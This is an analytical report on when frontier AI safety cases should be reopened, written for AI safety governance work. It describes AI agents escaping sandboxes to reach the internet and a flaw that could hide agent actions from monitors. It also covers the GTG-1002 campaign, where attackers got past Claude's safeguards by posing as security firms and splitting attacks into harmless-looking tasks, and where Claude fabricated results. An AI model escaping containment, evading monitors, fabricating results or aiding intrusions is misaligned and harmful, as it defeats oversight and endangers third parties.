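### A higher bar for resuming

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, who study AI governance, proposed a higher bar for resuming a project than for pausing it. With a single threshold, a small change in an uncertain estimate could stop a project one week and restart it the next. After an incident, a developer also has a specific reason to doubt its earlier judgement, so the evidence that satisfied it before would not be enough.

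The case for a higher bar is stronger when a developer can keep testing repairs until one passes. Suppose a test has a 10 per cent chance of passing an inadequate repair. A developer tries up to five inadequate repairs, tests each one independently, and restarts as soon as one passes. The chance that it restarts with an inadequate repair is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41 per cent. If the test passed only 1 per cent of inadequate repairs, that chance would be about 5 per cent.

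A higher bar for ending a pause may make staff hesitate to start one, and the response to the June alert suggests that they can already be too slow. Developers may also need to run a paused model to show that its repairs work. OpenAI dealt with this by allowing smaller experiments first, giving priority to safety research and reviewing other work case by case. A staged restart like this fits Alaga and Schuett's proposal if each stage has its own test. Their proposal doesn't specify how good the safeguards must be for each dangerous capability, so a developer could claim to meet a higher bar without saying what it required.

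In September 2026 OpenAI proposed to require safety cases before frontier training runs could continue. A written case would list the assumptions that must hold while the model trains, which would help with a problem that Alaga and Schuett's rule does not address. In May OpenAI staff saw agents that should not have had internet access reach the internet, but the company did not recognise how serious this was. In September it identified a failed assumption in its safety case and stopped related work across its most capable models. Other changes, including better monitoring and the memory of what happened in July, may explain much of the difference, but a stated assumption gives staff a clear reason to report a problem.

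The September incident also exposed a gap in the two assumptions OpenAI quoted, which covered internet access and detection but not how quickly staff would respond. Monitoring can replace containment only if someone stops the agent soon after the alert. Wijk and colleagues found that in July more than 50 agents joined the message board within a few hours of its first message, so two and a half hours could be long enough for a small breach to grow. A safety case for training should therefore include a maximum time to shut down a run and evidence from drills that staff can meet it.

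Such a case could also use red-team results to estimate how many flaws remain. In an invented example, two teams search the same research environment independently. One finds 12 flaws and the other finds 10, including 6 that the first team found. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which would make the total about 20. Together the teams found 16, which leaves about four. The true number is probably higher, because both teams are likely to find the easiest flaws. Reviewers would still learn more from a rough estimate than from a statement that OpenAI had repaired every flaw it found.

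Under the proposal, OpenAI would still judge its own work unless an outsider had to approve the safety case. ONR had that power when it allowed Hunterston B to restart, but METR and Redwood did not have it over OpenAI. OpenAI could adopt both a safety case, which makes its reasoning easier to challenge, and Alaga and Schuett's rule, which limits how readily it can accept that reasoning after a failure.

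### Judging a restart by the next incident

The restart of 7 July failed within a day. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about but left agents with access to the shared software store, and they found another flaw in it. This is strong evidence that the repairs were inadequate. It is also evidence against judging repairs by whether they close known routes, since a persistent agent may still find a new one.

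The September breach is harder to interpret. The August restart followed much more work, and OpenAI had said it was designing its controls so that one compromised system could not give higher-risk agents internet access. Yet the agent in September needed only a single gap in the network filtering. OpenAI then added blocking controls at two independent layers, either of which would have stopped the agent. In that environment, at least, the company did not yet have the layered protection it had described in August.

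The August measures may still have had some effect. Monitoring detected the September breach, and the agent only questioned a chatbot, whereas in July hundreds of agents had broken into another company. Better monitoring also finds incidents that would previously have been missed, so a simple count could make a safer system look worse. One breach is not enough to show how often breaches happen, but it does refute the assumption that the model *could not* reach the internet, because that assumption allowed no exceptions.

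It is also unclear whether a longer pause would have helped. OpenAI had tested its research environments with simulated attacks before the August restart, but the gap remained. During the September pause, teams of its own agents searched again and, in less than two weeks, found previously unknown flaws that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. That speed suggests that OpenAI had needed a better search in August more than extra time.

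Training had penalised the agent's behaviour, and that penalty may still have been useful, because a model often has to do something wrong before a penalty can teach it to stop. Containment therefore has to work during training, even if the finished model would behave well.

OpenAI based its October restart on a narrower finding than its earlier assumption that a model could not escape. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company concluded its tests had found no escape that was both easy for agents and hidden from its monitoring. That finding does not rule out difficult escapes, or easy ones that the monitoring would detect. It is a more realistic claim for agents this capable, but it depends heavily on monitoring and a quick shutdown.

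The day before OpenAI announced that training had resumed, METR and Redwood reported several vulnerabilities they had found in its internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, the protections on models in regular use. METR and Redwood had not verified those fixes, so outsiders had only OpenAI's word that agents could no longer use the vulnerabilities to hide their actions.

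## When an accepted frontier AI safety case should be reopened

OpenAI had no written standard for restarting its agents, and few of the other organisations had decided in advance what evidence would make them reconsider an accepted claim. The table compares the eight cases.

| Case | Trigger | Threshold | Who decided | Who had to prove what | Interim measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
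| Challenger | Damaged O-rings, then a forecast of cold | None written for the eve of launch | Thiokol's managers | Engineers had to prove danger | A launch constraint, waived each time | Launch and loss of the shuttle |
| US reactor licences | Evidence that objectors found late | It would probably change the result | The NRC | Objectors had to show that the evidence mattered | Varied; Three Mile Island Unit 1 stayed shut for six years | Most motions failed, and plants ran after repairs or with new conditions |
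| Hunterston B | The estimated number of cracks passed a limit | 350 cracked bricks | EDF, but ONR had to agree to a restart | EDF had to justify running the reactor | Reactor 3 shut for 29 months | Two more periods of about six months, then closure |
| Rosiglitazone | Combined results of many trials | A judgement of benefits against risks | The FDA and the EU | At first regulators had to show danger; by 2010 GSK in effect had to show safety | A stronger US warning | The US restricted the drug and later lifted the limits; the EU suspended it |
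| EU Code of Practice | Five listed grounds, or a six-month deadline | Reasonable grounds to think the justification is materially undermined | The developer, supervised by the AI Office | The developer has to justify the model | Restrictions "as necessary" | A standing rule, so no single outcome |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | A review by outsiders | None | Google DeepMind | In practice, the critics | None | No known reopening in response |
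| Claude Fable 5 | A reported jailbreak | None stated | The US Commerce Department | In practice, Anthropic had to satisfy officials | Model off for 19 days | The model returned with a stronger filter |
| OpenAI's agents | Escapes and an attack on another company | None written for restarting | OpenAI | OpenAI had to satisfy itself | Pauses of days to weeks | Work resumed, and another breach followed in September |

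Who had the burden of proof explains these outcomes better than the strength of the evidence does. The worried engineers at Thiokol had to show that the launch was unsafe, so the shuttle flew, while the operator at Hunterston had to show that Reactor 3 was safe, so it stayed shut. Nobody had proved either one dangerous. The FDA likewise restricted rosiglitazone only after it had begun to expect evidence of safety, though it also had less reason to wait once the RECORD trial had ended.

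Hunterston was the only case in which a numerical limit determined whether to reopen the claim. People could dispute what the next limit should be, but not whether the count had passed the old one. The EU Code's threshold for reopening is low, but the developer judges whether doubts are "material".

Thiokol, Google DeepMind and OpenAI judged their own systems and would have borne much of the cost of stopping. An outside decision-maker avoids that conflict of interest but can still be too slow, as the NRC was with Hartman's allegations about leak tests, or too vague, as the Commerce Department was with Fable 5.

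These eight cases cannot show how often accepted safety claims fail, because people argued about or wrote rules for all of them. There is little to study when a claim has held up for decades without dispute.

### Better elicitation

If testers get a model to do something its developer had said it could not do, the developer needs to know why the result changed before deciding how much of the safety case to reopen.

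- **The model changed.** Further training may have added the ability. The old test could have been right about the old version, and the developer needs a new safety case for the new one.
- **The tools changed.** The model is the same, but someone has connected it to software that lets it do more. The old claim may still be true within its original scope, but people are now using the model outside that scope.
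- **The original test was weak.** The ability was there all along, and better prompts or more time revealed it. The claim was poorly supported on the day the developer accepted it, and so was every other claim that relied on the same test.

Testers can often tell these explanations apart by running the new method on the old version of the model with the old tools. If the old version now succeeds too, the original test was weak. Developers should therefore keep old versions available for testing.

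Deciding when to reopen a safety case would be harder for a model that keeps learning from its users, because there would be no clear date on which it changed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates the problem with an imaginary coding assistant. Users often object when it refuses a request, and many of them have legitimate reasons. The assistant gradually learns to refuse less, although nobody has attacked it. The article suggests limiting how far such a model may drift from the version that evaluators tested, and re-evaluating it automatically if it drifts further. But the model could also learn from frequent tests, and might learn to pass them without becoming safer. The article notes that frontier models do not yet learn this way at scale.

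Recent measurements suggest that weak tests are a real problem, especially for cyberattacks. Tests are weak partly because testers limit how many tokens (short pieces of text) a model may read and write, which limits how long it can work on a task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised these limits for up to 12 models. They also let the models answer repeatedly and replace old parts of their working record with summaries. In some runs, they told the models whether each answer was correct.

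| Benchmark | Usual token limit | New limit | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 (in points on its own scale) |

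Results varied widely between models around the first two averages, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The gains in programming were small partly because testers already used generous limits. On a separate set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so even those scores understate what the models could do.

In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how long a hacking task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model's success rate falls below 80 per cent. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased this length for the best models from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is partly extrapolated, because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so a developer that keeps the same limit from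 year to year will underestimate its models by a growing margin.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with the security company Irregular, gives an example of how a larger token budget could affect a safety decision. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30 per cent of the time with 50 million, which could take it past a risk threshold. In AISI's own tests, models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only after the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. An attempt at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

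At that price, almost any attacker could have afforded the longer runs from the start. A developer that tested with 2 million tokens therefore ran a weak test, and it should not attribute the later result to a change in circumstances. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code already asks developers to consider the computing resources users can foreseeably have. If an attack had cost a million dollars at release and later cost $60, the fall in price would be a change in circumstances.

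*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger computation budgets raised scores on a test of attacking computer systems but made no meaningful difference on a test of investigating attacks. One benchmark of each kind is not enough to show that this pattern holds more widely, but if it does, cheaper computation would help attackers more than defenders.

Reopening a safety case only when a new model is released would miss much of the change in test results that comes from better elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by METR that, on certain tasks for AI agents, differences in elicitation affected results much more than differences between model versions. Developers' policies are also vague about how hard testers should try to elicit a model's capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one policy 75 per cent for explaining how its elicitation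 would match attackers' efforts. The policy linked the two but did not specify what resources it assumed attackers would have.

### The regress in capability tests

Better elicitation also faces the experimenters' regress that Collins found in the dispute over Weber's gravitational waves. Testers can learn a model's true ability only through elicitation, so they have no independent way to check their result. A developer can dismiss a frightening forecast as speculation, and a critic can blame poor elicitation whenever a model fails a test.

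AISI proposes raising the token budget until further increases no longer help the model complete harder tasks. This is a useful minimum, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that weak gains may reflect how testers set up the experiment. A model might stop improving at 50 million tokens with one set of tools but improve further with better ones.

Calibration can help test elicitation methods, as it helped test Weber's detectors. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained "password-locked" models, which showed certain abilities only when a prompt contained a password. Researchers could then check whether their elicitation methods recovered those abilities without the password. As with Weber's detectors, the calibration is informative only if what is planted, here an ability, resembles a real one that testers have missed.

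The regress affects failures much more than successes, because a run of failures is ambiguous, while a working attack shows that the model can produce one. A critic still has to show that the tester didn't supply the crucial step and that the model hadn't memorised the answer. Once someone else has reproduced the result under controlled conditions, the developer should reopen an inability argument that ruled it out, even if every earlier test found nothing.

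### Misuse after release: the GTG-1002 campaign

Testers can also learn about a model from how criminals and spies misuse it. On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted an espionage campaign by a group it called GTG-1002 and attributed to the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

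Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how attackers got past Claude's training by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and splitting each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude scanned networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. The attackers stepped in mainly to approve important steps, and Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Claude also sometimes fabricated results, such as passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its output.

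Whether the campaign contradicted a safety claim depends on what Anthropic had claimed. Its Responsible Scaling Policy at the time set formal capability thresholds for certain weapons, including biological ones, and for automated AI research. It set no threshold for cyberattacks and listed them only as an area to investigate. The campaign therefore did not cross a formal threshold or refute a published inability argument about hacking.

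The intrusion campaign would have contradicted two claims that a developer might reasonably make: that the model cannot carry out most of an intrusion, and that safeguards stop intrusions before they succeed. A few intrusions succeeded before Anthropic banned the accounts. A third claim, that safeguards keep serious misuse rare, could still be true. It is the closest to Anthropic's own description of its safeguards as generally effective, though attackers keep trying to get around them. But without a stated limit on acceptable misuse, nobody outside the company can tell whether the campaign fell within it.

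A numerical limit would help in deciding when to reopen a claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer accepts an average of one such campaign a year. If campaigns occur independently at that rate, the chance of at least one in the first three months is about 22 per cent, so a single campaign would be weak evidence against the claim. The chance of three or more in that time is about 0.2 per cent, so three would be a strong reason to reopen it.

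Even a single campaign can expose a fault in a safety case's reasoning. GTG-1002 succeeded partly because each job looked legitimate in isolation. If a developer had tested its filters only on single requests, the campaign would show that those tests had missed an important method of attack. The developer should then review that part of the safety case, even if the harm stayed within the accepted limit.

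Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned accounts, notified affected organisations and the authorities, and improved its classifiers for cyberattacks. It began developing ways to detect such campaigns earlier, and said it had incorporated the attack pattern into its safety controls and policies. The report contains no revised risk determination. Anthropic may have made one without publishing it, but repairing a safeguard does not determine whether the model's remaining risk is still acceptable.

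Anthropic also wrote that it had expected such abilities to develop but was surprised by how quickly attackers had used them at scale. Such a surprise is itself a reason to reconsider the forecasts in a safety case, because those forecasts determine how long a developer expects the case to remain valid.

### Evidence that turns out to be unsound

A safety claim can lose its support without any new sign of danger. For example, someone may discover that testers used the wrong version of the model, that the correct answers had leaked into its training data, or that the scoring program counted successes as failures. The developer may be tempted not to reopen the claim because these discoveries don't show that the model is dangerous.

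If some of the evidence for an accepted safety claim turns out to be faulty, whoever accepted the claim should ask whether they would have accepted it without that evidence, because the burden of proof is on the developer.

Discrediting one test can substantially raise the estimated chance that a model is dangerous. In an invented example, a developer initially thinks a model is as likely to be dangerous as safe. Two independent tests each give a result that is five times as likely if the model is safe. Together they reduce the estimated chance of danger to about 4 per cent. If one test proves worthless, the estimate goes back up to about 17 per cent, even though nobody has seen the model do anything wrong.

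The reason for the fault also matters, because a programming error affects the results from that program, whereas deliberate falsification casts doubt on everything the same people reported. The NRC's commissioners dealt with the falsified leak tests at Three Mile Island largely by keeping the people involved away from Unit 1. That reduced future risk but did not show which other records from those people were reliable.

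### A worked example of review and suspension

The following example, with invented numbers throughout, shows how a developer could decide whether new evidence justifies a review. The developer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that an accepted safety claim is false. It then receives evidence that is six times likelier if the claim is false than if it is true. The new probability is

(0.05 × 6) ÷ (0.05 × 6 + 0.95) = 0.30 ÷ 1.25 = 24 per cent.

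If the claim is false, the model will cause harm worth 100 units before the next scheduled review. An immediate review costs 10 units and has an 80 per cent chance of finding the error, in which case the developer can prevent the harm. Before the evidence arrived, the claim had a 5 per cent chance of being false, so the expected benefit of an immediate review was 0.05 × 0.80 × 100 = 4 units, less than its cost. The evidence raised that chance to 24 per cent and the expected benefit to 0.24 × 0.80 × 100 = 19.2 units, so the review is now worthwhile.

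The developer must decide separately whether to suspend the model during the review. If the claim is false, which has a probability of 0.24, leaving the model on sale during the review causes 10 units of harm, so the expected harm is 0.24 × 10 = 2.4 units. Suspending the model would deprive its users and developer of 15 units of benefit. The developer should therefore keep the model running while reviewing the claim.

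Changing one input at a time shows what each answer depends on.

| Input | Value in the example | Review is no longer worthwhile if it is | Suspension becomes worthwhile if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the claim is false | 24% | Below 12.5% | No value is high enough |
| Harm before the next scheduled review | 100 | Below about 52 | No effect |
| Chance that a review finds the error | 80% | Below about 42% | No effect |
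| Cost of the review | 10 | Above 19.2 | No effect |
| Harm during the review | 10 | No effect | Above 62.5 |
| Benefit lost through suspension | 15 | No effect | Below 2.4 |

Even if the developer were certain that the claim was false, suspension during the review would prevent 10 units of harm and cost 15, so stronger evidence alone could not justify suspension. In the dispute over Fable 5, Sacks was in effect arguing about the first row and Anthropic about the harm.

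A partial restriction can be worthwhile when a full suspension is not. If a temporary filter prevented 90 per cent of the harm during the review and reduced the benefit by only 2 units, it would save 2.16 units.

The example leaves out factors that could lower or raise the expected benefit of a review. If 10 of the 100 units of harm occur before the review ends, an immediate review can prevent only the other 90, and its expected benefit falls to about 17.3. A review might also wrongly condemn a safe model. But it may reveal faults that affect the developer's other models.

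The least reliable input is the estimate that the evidence is "six times likelier". If it were only twice as likely, the chance of a false claim would rise to 9.5 per cent and the benefit of a review to 7.6, which would not be enough. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the outside reviewers considered using ratios like this one but decided not to report numbers, because the estimates were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. Overlap matters because two independent findings, each with a ratio of six, would raise the chance of a false claim to about 65 per cent, but a second report of the same finding should leave it at 24 per cent.

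The method breaks down for catastrophic harm. If the harm during the review would be a million units instead of 10, suspension would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a false claim exceeded 15 in a million. By that standard, the developer should not have released the model when it put the chance at 5 per cent. If it had started from 5 in a million, the new evidence would raise the chance to about 30 in a million and justify suspension, but the same evidence would not justify it from a starting point of 0.5 in a million. Nobody can estimate the chance that a safety argument is wrong with that precision, and no later review could correct the mistake after an irreversible disaster.

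In such cases, a limit fixed in advance is more useful than a calculation made under pressure. The developer can specify an observable result, such as one reproduced success at a dangerous task, and commit to restricting the model if it appears. Choosing the limit still requires a judgement about risk, but the developer makes that judgement before knowing which answer would be convenient.

### Deliberation with changing facts

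A single calculation also assumes that the facts and options stay the same while people decide. The philosopher Douglas Walton and the computer scientists Alice Toniolo and Timothy Norman studied decisions in which the facts or options change. They started from a widely used model of deliberation by McBurney, Hitchcock and Parsons, which has eight stages: participants raise a question, share information, propose actions, consider them, revise them, recommend one, confirm it and close the discussion. Participants can add facts to the shared record only at the information stage, so the model has no proper way to handle what they learn later.

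*Towards a richer model of deliberation dialogue* (Walton, Toniolo and Norman, 2016) adds a move called "disclose", which lets participants introduce new facts throughout the argument. A new fact may send the group back to look for other proposals. In one example, a man follows the manual's instructions for removing a black line from his scanned pages, but the line is still there. Unless he can introduce that fact, he will keep proposing the same instructions.

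One test of the idea used software agents that had to coordinate disaster relief. In one case, an agent had to shut off a contaminated water supply that another agent needed for a field hospital. Across 275 pairs of plans, agents that could volunteer information resolved a median of 48 per cent of their conflicts, compared with 30 per cent for agents that could not. The agents that could volunteer information also abandoned fewer goals.

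Walton and colleagues' model mostly concerns facts that arrive before a decision. They say little about reopening a decision afterwards, only that a couple who have agreed to buy a flat could still reconsider before they commit themselves by making an offer. An accepted safety claim is already past that point, because customers and other decisions rely on it. To apply the model, a developer would have to add a rule for returning from the closing stage to the argument. A trigger and a reopening threshold provide that rule.

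The question may also change. In a later paper, *Dialectical Models of Deliberation, Problem Solving and Decision Making*, Walton, Toniolo and Norman call deliberation "dynamic" if new information can change the options. In their example, two people are choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream when the owner brings out cherry. Similarly, a developer may begin a safety review by asking whether to keep a model on sale and then learn that it could offer the model without one dangerous tool. The new option can lead to a better decision, but the developer should still record whether the accepted claim was true.

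Walton, Toniolo and Norman's (2016) view of the burden of proof fits safety decisions less well. They argue that participants in a deliberation may leave a criticism unanswered without breaking any rule. On those terms, Google DeepMind's silence about its outside reviewers would be acceptable. In a safety case, however, an unanswered criticism leaves the developer's argument incomplete.

Walton and colleagues also describe *inquiry*, a kind of dialogue in which people try to prove something to a high standard. Reopening a safety case combines inquiry with deliberation. The developer has to prove through inquiry that the claim still holds. Because someone has to act before the proof is complete, people also need to deliberate about what to do with the model in the meantime.

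An open record could also keep the argument going forever. Walton and colleagues recognise this and propose ten criteria for judging whether a deliberation has succeeded. These include whether the information was accurate and complete, whether participants considered every proposal and argument they should have, and whether personal attacks or dominant personalities distorted the discussion. Participants close the discussion when they agree that it has met the criteria. This works for people who share a goal, but an opponent who benefits from delay could refuse to agree. Walton and colleagues also allow a vote when time runs out and an evaluation by another group that reads the record. For a disputed safety claim, the outside evaluation would be safer.

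### Manufactured doubt and impossible thresholds

Some people challenge accepted findings because they benefit from delay. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product". Tobacco companies did not need to prove smoking was safe as long as the public and politicians thought the question was still open. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced similar campaigns over acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010).

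The philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner asked in 2015 when dissent damages science itself. Their main example was climate research, where scientists had to spend time answering endless objections and some became afraid to state their conclusions plainly. They proposed that dissent from a hypothesis is harmful to knowledge if it meets four conditions together:

- wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences;
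- the dissenting research violates established scientific standards;
- it tolerates risks to the public in order to avoid risks to producers;
- the two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

These conditions fit a company that disputes evidence of danger much better than they fit a critic who disputes a claim of safety. Such a critic is usually trying to reduce the risk to the public, so the third condition does not apply. It could apply to a developer that demands ever more proof before it accepts that a jailbreak is serious. An organisation can therefore manufacture doubt to keep a safety claim closed as well as to reopen one. The conditions would not cover a competitor that makes groundless complaints to keep a rival's model off the market, because those complaints mainly harm a producer.

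The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argue in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that nobody has found criteria that reliably identify harmful dissent. People may disagree about which standards a study has to meet and how much risk to the public is too much. If officials use unreliable criteria to dismiss critics, they may silence useful objections and give the public more reason to distrust them. This problem is serious for frontier AI, where methods are new and there are few established standards to violate. In 2024, for example, a developer might have dismissed a tester for departing from normal practice by using 50 million tokens.

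Judging the evidence is safer than judging the motives of the person who presents it. Amazon had business interests in the dispute over Fable 5, but anyone with Amazon's report could test whether the jailbreak worked. A challenger's interests matter more when others cannot check the result.

A high threshold for reopening a safety case can exclude sound challenges as well as groundless ones, especially when outsiders cannot see the evidence. The objectors at Oyster Creek lacked the operator's measurements, whereas Nissen and Wolski had GSK's published trial results. Giving outsiders better access to the evidence lets more sound challenges succeed without lowering the standard of proof.

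Developers can also screen challenges before committing to a full review. Suppose a developer receives 100 challenges in a year, 2 of which concern claims that are false. As in the worked example, a full review costs 10 units and prevents an expected 80 units of harm if the claim is false. Reviewing every challenge would cost 1,000 units and prevent an expected 160 units of harm. Now suppose the developer first gives each challenge a quick check, which costs 0.5 units and passes 90 per cent of the sound challenges and 5 per cent of the groundless ones. The developer would then carry out about seven full reviews. Together, the checks and reviews would cost about 117 units and prevent an expected 144 units of harm.

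That margin depends on a good screen. If the screen let through 10 per cent of the groundless challenges, the total cost would rise to about 166 units, more than the harm prevented. A developer could make the screen stricter, but it would then reject more sound challenges and might never find out. An outside body could audit a random sample of the rejections. Written reasons for each rejection would help the auditors and let challengers see what evidence was missing.

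Challengers should also have to bring something new if they return after a rejection. American courts apply a similar rule when someone asks an agency to reconsider a decision. A new elicitation method should meet this requirement even if the model hasn't changed. Otherwise, a developer could use the first failed challenge to block further challenges to a weak test.
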